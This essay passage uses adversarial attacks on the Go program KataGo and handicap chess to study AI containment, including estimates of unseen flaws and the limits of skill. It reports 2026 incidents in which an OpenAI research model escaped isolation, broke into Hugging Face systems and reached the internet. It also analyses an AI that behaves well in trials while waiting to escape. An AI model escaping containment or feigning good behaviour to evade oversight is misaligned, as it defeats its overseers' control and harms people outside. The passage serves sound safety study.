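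When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different exploit. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

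This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each with one correct move that would have saved it, and let it examine a billion positions before choosing. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

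The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and an author who was new to the game beat it. No single rating can describe its results, because by the Elo formula a 97% score puts it about 600 points above a program that beats professionals, while its results against people put it far below that program.

### Nine stones in the wrong direction

The world's best player needs about two extra stones to compete with KataGo. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it in Seoul with that handicap. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points at the start.

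Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, reports that he won the third by 11.5 points without fierce fighting in the middle of the game. In the second game he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. titotal exchanged pieces against Stockfish for the same reason. Winning two games out of three is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%, so the break-even handicap could well be one stone or three.

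Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the attack paper, studied the attacker's games and learned to build and capture the ring without help from a computer. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine used this method, with no extra stones, to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that the team hadn't set up. Pelrine then gave the program 3, 5 and 9 extra stones and won in every case, even though a professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

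Shin received two stones from KataGo and Pelrine gave it nine, a difference of eleven. The comparison is rough, because they played different versions of KataGo and Pelrine played only a few games at each handicap. But the exploit clearly reversed the direction of the handicap. Ordinary handicap games would not have revealed this, however many people played, because they measure how many stones someone needs when playing normal Go.

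KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. Its developer, David Wu, had noticed that Go programs misjudged ring-shaped groups. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had turned that weakness into a way to win.

The exploit that beat KataGo helped the weaker player, so it isn't evidence that unknown exploits generally favour the more intelligent side. People might find one in an AGI. But if an AI contained by a handicap finds an exploit, the operators' estimate of that handicap can become worthless. KataGo's defeat shows that even a side with enormous skill and a large head start can be beaten by an exploit.

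### Repairs that held until the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on some games that started partway through a ring attack. These made up a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the repaired program, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

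Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. The first alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's neural network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each version.

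| Defender | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rise from 47% to 75% shows that more than a year of repairs had not removed KataGo's weakness. It doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat, because each version faced a different attacker. All the attacks in the table used some form of ring. They differed mainly in the ring's size and the group inside it, and a human defender would hardly notice the differences. An amateur can stop all of them by capturing the inner group in time.

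The researchers also found an exploit that didn't involve a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives its opponent two stones, as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when it searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

In the nine-round experiment, each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had not taken part in those rounds. It used less than 5% of the defender's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. But it won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the repairs had made some attacks much harder.

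*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) covers a hybrid of the two types of network, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo has had two more years of training since the May 2024 version, and its developers have added support for transformers. Those changes may have made it harder to exploit, but the vision transformer's results give little reason to expect that a new type of network is enough. Shin's match in July 2026 doesn't show whether KataGo is now harder to exploit, because he won by ordinary play.

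Similar problems occur outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. The attacking program succeeded 91% of the time, and retraining the defender cut this to 16%. Successful attacks at the original weak point fell by 96%. After the attacker was retrained, it made most of its successful attacks at a weak point it had not used before.

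### What an open world adds

The Go programs missed an exploit made up entirely of legal moves. Someone defending a computer network or a laboratory may also be unaware that some moves exist. This is a different kind of ignorance, and economists have developed a theory of it.

In ordinary game theory, a player can be uncertain about a great deal but knows all the possibilities. A poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards but can list every hand the opponent might hold. In *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (2013), Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper study games with unawareness, in which each player has a separate picture of the game that may leave out some of the available actions. A player who is unaware of an action has never thought of it, which is different from thinking it unlikely. If the opponent then does something the player can't explain with their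 current picture, the player has to adopt a larger one.

Suppose a guard can watch either a door or a window, and tosses a coin to choose. A prisoner who can't see the guard gets out half the time, whichever exit they try. The guard's estimate of 50% is correct if the cell has only two exits. If there is also a drain that only the prisoner knows about, the true figure is 100%. More careful arithmetic wouldn't help the guard, because the probabilities for the door and the window already add up to one.

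The guard may suspect a third exit without knowing what it is. That is a good reason to add a second guard outside the building, but it doesn't provide a better estimate than 50%. To calculate one, the guard would need to know how likely the unknown exit is to exist and how often the prisoner would use it.

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed a related limit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a major work behind modern decision theory. His method requires a person to list the possible states of the world and the available acts, and work out the outcome of each act in each state. In one example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states (good or rotten) and three acts, the cook has six outcomes to compare.

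Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. The method works when a person can safely ignore everything outside the small world, such as the chance that the kitchen is on fire. Savage thought it absurd to apply the method to all of life, and observed that nobody could fully apply it even to planning a picnic or playing chess. Chess requires too much calculation, and planning a picnic also requires deciding which possibilities to consider.

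Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, coined the term "ludic fallacy" for the mistake of treating real risks like those in games, where the rules and odds are known. His main example in *The Black Swan* (2007) is a casino that had spent heavily on surveillance and on controlling its gambling losses. Its largest losses and near-losses had nothing to do with gambling. A tiger mauled its star performer, a contractor with a grievance tried to blow up the building, an employee failed for years to file required tax forms, and kidnappers took the owner's daughter. Even correct calculations about the casino's card tables would not have predicted these events.

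Reasoning from a chess handicap to containment doesn't always commit this fallacy. Someone who concludes only that a weaker player can win with enough help hasn't assumed anything about real-world odds. But it is a fallacy to measure how often an AI gets past five known safeguards and treat the result as its chance of escape, because the AI may have ways out that nobody has found.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

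Although nobody can list flaws that they haven't found, there is a way to estimate how often such flaws would turn up in further tests. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If n tests have revealed f1 flaws exactly once each, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new flaw is

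P(new) = f1/n

Suppose that 10,000 tests reveal 12 flaws exactly once each, and any number of others more than once. The estimate is then

12/10,000 = 0.0012, or 0.12%

We can see why this works by setting aside one of the 10,000 results at random. The chance that it shows a flaw that none of the other 9,999 show is exactly 12 in 10,000, because only 12 tests revealed a flaw that no other test did. If all the tests are random draws from the same source, the result set aside is just like that of a new test made after the other 9,999.

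The method doesn't require anyone to know how many flaws there are or what they look like. Its average error is at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points here. Luck adds more error, since another 10,000 tests might have produced 7 such flaws or 18. Even so, the true chance is very likely to be between 0.05% and 0.2%.

Marcel Böhme applied the method to software in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). In fuzzing, a common way to test a program, testers feed it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Böhme compared each input to an animal caught by an ecologist, and each kind of program behaviour to a species. If nearly every new catch belongs to a species already caught many times, there is little point in continuing. Testers can use the same estimate to decide when to stop.

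For a program that faces the same kind of random inputs after release, 0.12% is a meaningful measure of the risk per use. But over 1,000 further uses, the chance of meeting at least one flaw that the tests missed would be about 70%.

The estimate covers only how often unseen flaws turn up by chance, so it fails when an intelligent attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a flaw appears in one random test in a million. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 random tests will all miss it, and it adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the chance that the next test finds something new. But an attacker who knows about the flaw can trigger it every time. The rings that made KataGo lose were extremely rare in ordinary games, but Pelrine could produce them in almost every game.

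A natural solution is to count attacks by skilled attackers instead of random tests, but this requires deciding which flaws are the same. The nine rounds of attack and defence on Go produced nine attackers, each with its own version of the ring. If each version is a separate flaw, all nine appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next attack will be new is 9/9, or 100%. If every ring is the same flaw, no flaw appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. Counting a single flaw is more sensible for a human defender, because one simple precaution stops every ring. But the Go programs learned to stop one ring without learning to stop the next, so counting nine flaws was closer to the truth for them.

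The nine attacks weren't independent draws either, because each attacker trained against a defender that had already learned from the previous one. Böhme and colleagues found in 2021 that the estimate is biased even in ordinary fuzzing if the tool uses what it has found to choose its next inputs. An attacker that deliberately avoids everything the defender has tested is a much more extreme case of this.

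### Defending without a complete list

One way to defend against exploits nobody has found is to use several layers of defence, so that a flaw in one layer isn't enough for an attack to succeed. This works best if the layers have different flaws, which can be hard to achieve. In Go, people used the ring attack to beat KataGo and at least four other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which separate teams had built. A defence that combined KataGo with four of those programs would have had five layers with the same blind spot. If there is a 5% chance that one exploit defeats every layer, adding more layers of the same kind can't bring the risk from an attacker able to find it below 5%.

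A layer of a different kind could help much more, even if it were weaker. For example, an amateur watching KataGo's games would see the danger to the ring and could save it with one move. One of Tseng and colleagues' definitions of robustness requires that a program never lose in a way that an ordinary skilled person could have prevented by taking over at the right moment. None of the programs they tested met it. In practice, the amateur would also have to know when to overrule a much stronger program that estimated its chance of winning at 99%.

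Another approach is to reduce the attack surface, the set of ways an attacker can interact with the defence. Go's attack surface is already narrow, since an attacker can only place a stone or pass, yet KataGo was still exploited. But operators can make some interfaces far narrower than Go's. If an AI may give only 20 yes-or-no answers, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers, and the operators could in principle examine the consequences of every one. They would then have a complete list for that channel, but the list would not cover channels they had overlooked, such as the timing of the answers.

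Which actions the operators remove also matters. The 2026 paper *When Actions Disappear* studies game-playing programs from which an adversary removes some of the legal moves. Choosing which moves to remove had 2.2 times the effect of removing them at random in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in a version with 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training. Operators who want to restrict an AI could benefit from the same effect, but they would first need to know which of its actions matter most, which is harder if they don't know all of its possible actions.

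Defenders can also search for exploits as hard as attackers do. AI companies do this when they test their own containment. The Go experiments are somewhat encouraging, because learning to stop a known attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

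Matching the attacker's effort may still not be enough, because the attacker needs only one exploit that the defender missed. Suppose that a system has 20 flaws and that each side independently has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 flaws is

1 - 0.91^20 = 0.85

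If the defender instead has a 99% chance of finding each flaw, the figure falls to about 17%, so a much more thorough search helps a great deal. But nobody knows the real number of flaws, and with 200 instead of 20, the figure would be 84%.

### Proof with and without a list

KataGo lost to Pelrine despite having a complete list of legal moves and nine extra stones, so such a list doesn't make a handicap reliable. But it does make some proofs possible. In Go, a group of stones is pass-alive if the opponent can't capture it even if its owner always passes. A player who starts with enough pass-alive groups to control most of the board can win by passing for the rest of the game. Even an undiscovered exploit can't change this, because the proof covers every legal move.

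People can sometimes prove a limit on actions they cannot list, if they know something true of every possible action. Nobody could list all the ways of sending a message from the Moon to the Earth, but every one takes more than a second, because nothing travels faster than light. A defence that relied only on this delay would be safe from unknown methods, as long as the physics is right.

Most proposed safeguards for an AGI don't rest on a limit of that kind. They might still work, just as a safe can protect its contents even if its maker doesn't know every method of burglary. But it is hard to know how far to trust an estimate of their strength. Before the ring attack, a Go player's estimate of the handicap needed against KataGo would have been wrong by about eleven stones. That is a huge error, but it could never have exceeded the 361 points on the board. Nobody knows of a comparable maximum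 for the error in an estimate of how well an AGI's operators have contained it.

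## Whether skill has a limit

The rules of a board game limit both how well anyone can play and how far anyone can misjudge a handicap. The claim that the handicap needed to contain an AGI eventually stops growing depends on whether skill at escaping containment also has a limit.

### Perfect play in a finite game

Zermelo's theorem, which Ernst Zermelo proved for chess in 1913, covers games in which two players take turns, both see the whole position and chance plays no part. If such a game must end after a finite number of moves, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Chess must end because its rules stop any game that goes on too long without a capture or a pawn move.

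The proof works backwards from the finished positions, each of which is labelled a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A position one move earlier is a win for the player to move if they can reach a position labelled as their win. If they can't, but can reach a draw, it is a draw. If every move leads to a win for the opponent, it is a loss. Repeating this step eventually gives the starting position a label, which is the result of perfect play.

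The theorem guarantees that the label exists, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computing. In 2007, after 18 years of work, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that checkers is a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the team had to examine only a tiny fraction of them, because once it found one good reply to a move, it could ignore the other replies.

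Takizawa (2023) proved by computer, in *Othello is Solved*, that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is also a draw when both sides play perfectly. The solution includes one such game, and if an opponent departs from it at any point, Takizawa's software is guaranteed at least a draw.

Nobody has solved chess, which has more than 10^44 positions. A computer checking a billion billion positions a second would need over 200 million times the age of the universe to check them all. Existing tables give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32.

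Still, chess is very probably a draw. Kaufman estimates that moving first is worth at most about a quarter of a pawn, while a player needs an advantage of roughly 0.7 pawns to force a win. The best engines also draw nearly all their games against each other when they start from normal openings. These draws aren't proof, because the engines could share a blind spot, as the Go programs did with the ring attack.

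### Winning a lost position

By Kaufman's figures, a player who starts without the pawn in front of the king's bishop is close to the border between a draw and a loss. A player who starts without a knight is about 2.8 pawns behind, far past that border. However skilled the stronger player is, they can win or draw from that position only if the weaker player makes a mistake.

A toy model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a human with an extra piece needs 60 moves to win, that a single serious mistake would throw the win away, and that the chance of one is 1% on each move. The chance of getting through the game without a serious mistake is

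0.99^60 = 0.55

If the chance of a serious mistake is 2% per move, the result is

0.98^60 = 0.30

If an engine doubles its human opponent's error rate by steering the game into confusing positions, the human's chance of winning therefore falls from 55% to 30%.

A larger handicap lets the human afford more mistakes. With an error rate of 2%, the chance of making at most one serious mistake is

0.98^60 + 60 × 0.02 × 0.98^59 = 0.66

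and the chance of making at most two is 0.88. In this model, a handicap that allows for two mistakes more than makes up for the doubled error rate.

Real mistakes are more common in complicated positions, which is why exchanging pieces helps the side that is ahead. Kaufman (2024), in *What Your Engine is Trying to Tell You*, says that an endgame with one extra pawn may be easier to win than a middlegame with an extra queen.

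Players also make more mistakes when they are short of time. Kaufman, a grandmaster aged 78, wrote in December 2025 that he generally lost to Leela at queen odds in blitz but generally won in rapid games. In bullet chess, where each player has only a minute or two, the best score anyone had as Black against the queen-odds engine over at least ten games was almost 35% as of April 2025, according to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. With perfect play, the human would win from the starting position every time, whatever the speed of the game.

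### The best result against a fallible person

Two players who both play perfectly can differ in how often they beat someone who makes mistakes. In nine men's morris, a board game that is a draw with perfect play, a player often has several moves that keep the draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that chooses among these moves by how hard they make the game for the opponent. In the standard version of the game, once the program reached a position where correct play led to one especially difficult kind of draw, its opponent almost always made a mistake and lost. A program that chose at random among the drawing moves would also play perfectly, but it would win less often.

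Chess has two limits on skill. One is the result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. The other is the best average result that a player could get against a particular person, which is at least as high. This second limit must exist if the person's habits stay the same, because chess has a finite number of possible strategies and at least one of them does best against that person.

To reach this higher limit, an engine would have to predict correctly how its opponent would play in every position. Leela's engines are probably still far from it. Kaufman and another developer describe several possible improvements, such as training an engine from scratch for odds games instead of adapting an existing network, which might eventually make it stronger. The other developer reports that if Leela searches for long enough, it finds the refutations of its own tricks and stops trying them,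 even though a human might have missed those refutations.

The handicap people need, even against the best possible engine, could also shrink as they gain experience. Blass (2025), who organised the Jerusalem event, expects that if the best players scored 50% at some handicap in classical chess, they would learn from the games and do better in a rematch.

### A rating for perfect play

Kaufman's 2024 table of handicaps, which uses Chess.com ratings for rapid games, puts perfect play at about 4000. According to the table, a perfect player would break even against a human rated 2000 if it played without its two knights, and against one rated between 1600 and 1800 if it played without its queen.

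Kaufman explained how he arrived at such a figure in *ideas for odd humans championship against engines*, a discussion that Blass began in December 2024. The best engines had ratings just under 3600 on the list kept by SSDF, a Swedish association that tests chess programs. They were gaining only a few points a year because nearly all their games ended in draws. Kaufman assumed that the most an engine could reach under those conditions was 3700. But a stronger engine could also choose less drawish openings and take more risks, which he guessed would increase rating differences by about a third. Measuring from a base of 2800, he got

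2800 + (3700 - 2800) × 4/3 = 4000

Another participant's extrapolation from the share of draws had given 4200.

Kaufman then estimated what each handicap would cost a perfect player in classical chess. He put a pawn at 260 rating points, a knight at 3.5 pawns, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9.5, and subtracted a quarter of a pawn because the side giving odds moves first. Losing the queen would therefore cost

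(9.5 - 0.25) × 260 = 2,405 points

and a perfect player without its queen would break even with a human rated 1595.

The table below compares these limits with Kaufman's estimates for Leela after the Jerusalem event. The limit for two knights comes from the same arithmetic.

| Handicap in classical chess | Human who would break even with a perfect player | Human who breaks even with Leela |
|---|---|---|
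| Knight | 3155 | About 2600 |
| Rook | 2765 | About 2400 |
| Two knights | 2245 | About 2000 |
| Queen | 1595 | Not measured |

Leela is below all three limits that have a classical estimate, but the gap is smaller at larger handicaps. It is 555 points at knight odds and 245 at two-knight odds.

At queen odds, Leela may already have passed the limit of 1595 that Kaufman's arithmetic sets for a perfect player in classical chess. Kaufman estimated in March 2025 that Leela broke even in blitz with players rated between 2300 and 2400. At rook odds, the Leela Chess Zero project found a difference of about 600 points between blitz and classical results. Subtracting 600 points suggests that Leela would break even at queen odds with classical players rated 1700 to 1800. This conversion is rough, because the 600 points come from a different handicap and mostly from much stronger opponents. But if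 it is roughly right, 1595 is too low, since Leela doesn't play perfectly.

The blitz results also exceed the 2024 table. Kaufman allowed 200 points for the difference between rapid and blitz. Subtracting that from Leela's blitz result at queen odds leaves 2100 to 2200, at least 300 points above the table's limit for a perfect player. In March 2026, in the discussion where Whittington questioned the value of blitz games, Kaufman similarly wrote that players below FIDE Master level generally can't win a blitz match at queen odds.

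For games in which Leela gives a queen in return for a knight, the table implies that a perfect player would break even with someone rated about 2100 on Chess.com. In the 2026 challenge, Leela Chess Zero calculated a performance of 2614 on FIDE's classical scale, or about 2400 after the same allowance. Strong players tend to have higher ratings on Chess.com than with FIDE, so putting both figures on the same scale would probably widen the gap.

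A larger adjustment for time control would change the result. In December 2024 Kaufman wrote that handicaps in human blitz games are worth only about half as many rating points as in his classical calculation. Halving the rating value of a queen handicap raises the limit for a perfect player from 1595 to about 2800, well above anything Leela has achieved. The engines have therefore exceeded Kaufman's published table, but not every reasonable estimate of perfect play.

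The more basic problem is that the 4000 figure comes from games on even terms, where engines have almost stopped gaining rating points because they keep drawing. Progress in odds games depends on finding moves that people answer badly. In December 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project expected odds engines to keep improving much faster than engines can in ordinary chess.

Expert opinion about the limit has also changed quickly. In the December 2024 discussion, Kaufman thought an engine might some day beat the world's best player at knight odds in classical chess, and said he would have ruled it out a year earlier. He gave an engine a small but real chance at rook odds, which he called the absolute limit. Blass said that by October 2025, Kaufman and others on the Leela team believed an engine would eventually win at rook odds. Blass himself guessed that the right handicap was less than a knight.

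Skill still has a limit in chess, because no engine can win with only a king. But Zermelo's theorem doesn't help us find the smallest handicap that no engine could overcome, and people who have studied the question for years disagree by more than a pawn.

### Whether the world has a best possible strategy

Zermelo's theorem doesn't apply to containment, where both sides hide information, act at the same time and face chance events. But these differences alone would not remove the limit on skill. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that if two players with opposed interests each have a finite list of strategies and can choose from it at random, each has a best average result that they can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing among the three options at random with equal probability guarantees an average score of one half.

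The missing list of moves is a more serious problem. Suppose two players each write down a whole number and the larger number wins. Every choice loses to any larger number, so there is no best strategy. Nobody knows whether containment resembles this game, but we can't use von Neumann's theorem to rule that out without a complete list of strategies.

One limit applies to every contest, because an AI's chance of escaping can't exceed 100%. But the limit claim holds only if some handicap keeps this chance close to zero even for the best possible AI.

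### The case for a low limit

Any AI has to obey the laws of physics. For example, an engine that takes in heat at a temperature T1 and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature T2, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most

1 - T2/T1

of the heat into work. At 1,800 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 83%. The best gas-fired power stations already reach about 64%, so even a perfect engineer working between those temperatures could get only about 30% more electricity from the same fuel.

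Computation has limits too. An AI can't break a long random password by trying every possibility, any more than it can solve chess by checking every position. An encryption method called the one-time pad is secure even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It combines the message with a secret random key of the same length, so without the key, every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text.

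A simple calculation supports Barak and Edelman's argument that chaos limits prediction. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the weather 1,000 times more accurately would then extend the forecast by

2 × log2(1000) = 20 days

and measuring it a million times more accurately would add only 40. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller still, because errors at small scales grow faster.

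Experience with chess also suggests that greater intelligence often improves on human ideas without overturning them. AlphaZero learned the game without studying human play, yet it rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries. An AI that designed factories or power stations might likewise use familiar methods, but more efficiently.

### The case for a high limit

All of these limits are well above the level of skill needed to defeat people. AlphaZero's openings were familiar, but it could beat any grandmaster on even terms. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, although today's best engines would win almost every game against it. Chess programs passed the best humans long before they came near perfect play, and the same could happen in hacking or persuasion.

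The physical limits are also far above what human brains can do. Nerve signals travel at little more than 100 metres a second, while signals in an optical cable travel more than a million times faster. A brain uses about 20 watts, and a large data centre can use several million times as much. More speed or power doesn't automatically produce better decisions, so these ratios can't be converted into skill. But they give no reason to think evolution stopped near the best possible design.

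Limits on brute-force computation are also weaker than they look, because a problem can sometimes be solved without trying every possibility. Schaeffer's team solved checkers without examining most of its positions, and an intruder who can persuade someone to reveal a password doesn't have to guess it. Unpredictability affects the operators too, since they can't be confident that an escape attempt will fail if nobody can predict its outcome.

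How far machines can surpass humans may also depend on the number of available strategies. They can surpass us by far more in chess than in tic-tac-toe, and the real world has more strategies than chess, so the possible gap there may be larger still.

The pattern is suggestive, but a larger game doesn't always leave more room for skill. In the version of Nim in which players add 1 to 4 to a running count, raising the target from 21 to 1,000,001 makes the game much longer. But a person who knows the trick can play it perfectly by always leaving a count that is one more than a multiple of five. The room for greater skill depends on how many good strategies people haven't found, and counting the possible strategies doesn't measure that.

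Judging by the arguments on both sides, some goals are probably out of reach for any intelligence, but people are probably not yet near the limit in most of the skills an escape would require. Persuasion, hacking and strategy each have their own limit, so an AI that could do little better than people at one might still be far better at another.

### What would establish the limit claim

A limit that holds for every AI has to come from the handicap itself. In chess, the proof that a lone king can't win doesn't depend on the player's skill. The equivalent for containment would be a proof that no sequence of actions possible under a given handicap leads to an escape.

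People may be able to prove that greater skill would gain an AI nothing if it can give only 20 yes-or-no answers and they have checked every possible sequence of answers and ruled out other channels.

Most handicaps don't provide a proof like this. Delaying an AI's network access or adding more guards may lower the chance that a particular AI escapes, but a more capable one might overcome the same measures. We can't learn from chess whether greater capability would ever stop helping an AI escape, because the limit in chess comes from its rules.

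Even if skill has no limit, there could be a handicap large enough to contain each AI. Suppose that each tenfold increase in an AI's skill required one more independent safeguard. Some number of safeguards would be enough for each AI, but no single number would be enough for all of them. People would have to judge how capable a new AI was and strengthen its containment before running it.

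## Whether trial and error is possible with one chance

If no single handicap is enough for every AI, people need a way to find out how much containment each new AI requires. Chess players find handicaps by trial and error. That method can work for containment only if people can run trials that resemble the case that matters, and can still run another after one fails.

### Containment failures that OpenAI survived

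Containment can be tested deliberately, as in AISI's attacks on simulated networks, or by accident. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the company's isolation during an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cites the incident as one of two signs of growing risk. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks.

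The next failure came on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run earlier but failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

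OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, meaning a structured argument from evidence that the risk was acceptable. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected this in time for OpenAI to correct the fault.

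OpenAI made extensive corrections. It now trains its most capable models offline, behind three layers of isolation, and monitors everything they produce. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company's strongest models attacked the new containment and found further weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. A central system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The output also stops if that system breaks down.

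The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, while the two and a half hours include the time people took to understand the alert and decide what to do, which a faster switch doesn't shorten.

These events follow the procedure behind the method claim, in that a defence failed and people noticed, repaired it and tried again. But the repairs after July did not prevent the failure in September, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

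### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a laboratory now runs 300 trials of its improved containment and the AI doesn't get out in any of them. If the true chance of failure were 1% per trial, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99^300 = 0.049

or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make the record even less likely. Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n trials without a failure put the rate below about 3/n. A laboratory that wanted to show a rate below one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean trials, and for one in a million it would need about three million.

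Even 300 clean trials leave a lot of room for failure. Someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now put the chance of getting through another 300 trials without a failure at

301/601 = 0.50

Trial and error might be acceptable if each failure meant a ten-day pause, but it would be a terrible risk if one failure could be permanent.

These calculations also assume that the next case comes from the same source as the trials, with the same kind of AI, the same defences and the same opportunities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the real case differs from the trials in some way that matters, and that containment would then fail half the time. If the failure rate is otherwise 1%, the overall chance of failure is

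0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

or about 6%. A million more clean trials could bring the first term close to zero, but the total would still be 5%. To lower it further, the laboratory would need trials that were more like the real case, or a good reason to think that the difference didn't matter.

### An AI that waits

An AI might create such a difference by behaving well until it expected an escape to succeed. Bayes' rule shows what a clean record would then be worth. After some evidence, the odds between two explanations are

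new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under one explanation)/(chance of it under the other)

Suppose the laboratory starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its containment is sound rather than that the AI is waiting to escape. Sound containment would produce a clean record, and so would an AI that makes no attempt during the trials. Because the record is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds remain 9 to 1 after 300 trials or three million.

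The record does count as evidence that the AI isn't impatient. The table adds a third possibility, an impatient AI that tries to escape in every trial and succeeds in 1% of them.

| Possibility | Probability before the trials | Chance of 300 trials without an escape | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment is sound | 80% | 100% | 88.4% |
| The AI is impatient | 10% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
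| The AI is waiting | 10% | 100% | 11.1% |

The trials nearly rule out the impatient AI. They also make the waiting AI slightly more likely than before, because part of the probability assigned to the impatient AI shifts to it. A laboratory that looked only at the combined probability of the two dangerous possibilities would see it fall from 20% to under 12%, and might wrongly expect more trials to lower it further.

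Yudkowsky gives an everyday version of the problem in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Watching how a person handles ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion. A dishonest person can work out when stealing is worthwhile, so they will probably return the ten dollars.

The example with the table assumes that the AI waits perfectly, and a real one might not. If it mistook a test for a real opportunity in 1% of trials, it would have a 95% chance of making at least one attempt in 300 trials. Testers can encourage such mistakes by staging false opportunities. But a more capable AI would probably make fewer of them, and testers would need proportionally more trials. At one mistake in 100,000 trials, they would need about 300,000 trials for the same chance of catching it.

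Evidence other than behaviour can also help distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI checks how easy its models are to monitor, and 日本時事新聞 reports the company's example of a model that is easier to catch because it writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning. Suppose a waiting AI would reveal its plan this way 90% of the time, a harmless one never would, and the monitors find nothing. The 11.1% in the table then falls to about 1.2%. This result depends on the 90% figure, which would itself have to come from trials with AIs already known to be waiting.

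### Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect AGI to be fatal. Near the top, he wrote that people need to get an AI's goals right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI is intelligent enough to kill everyone if something goes wrong. He accepted that people could learn many things beforehand from weaker systems, and that the problem was solvable in principle. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

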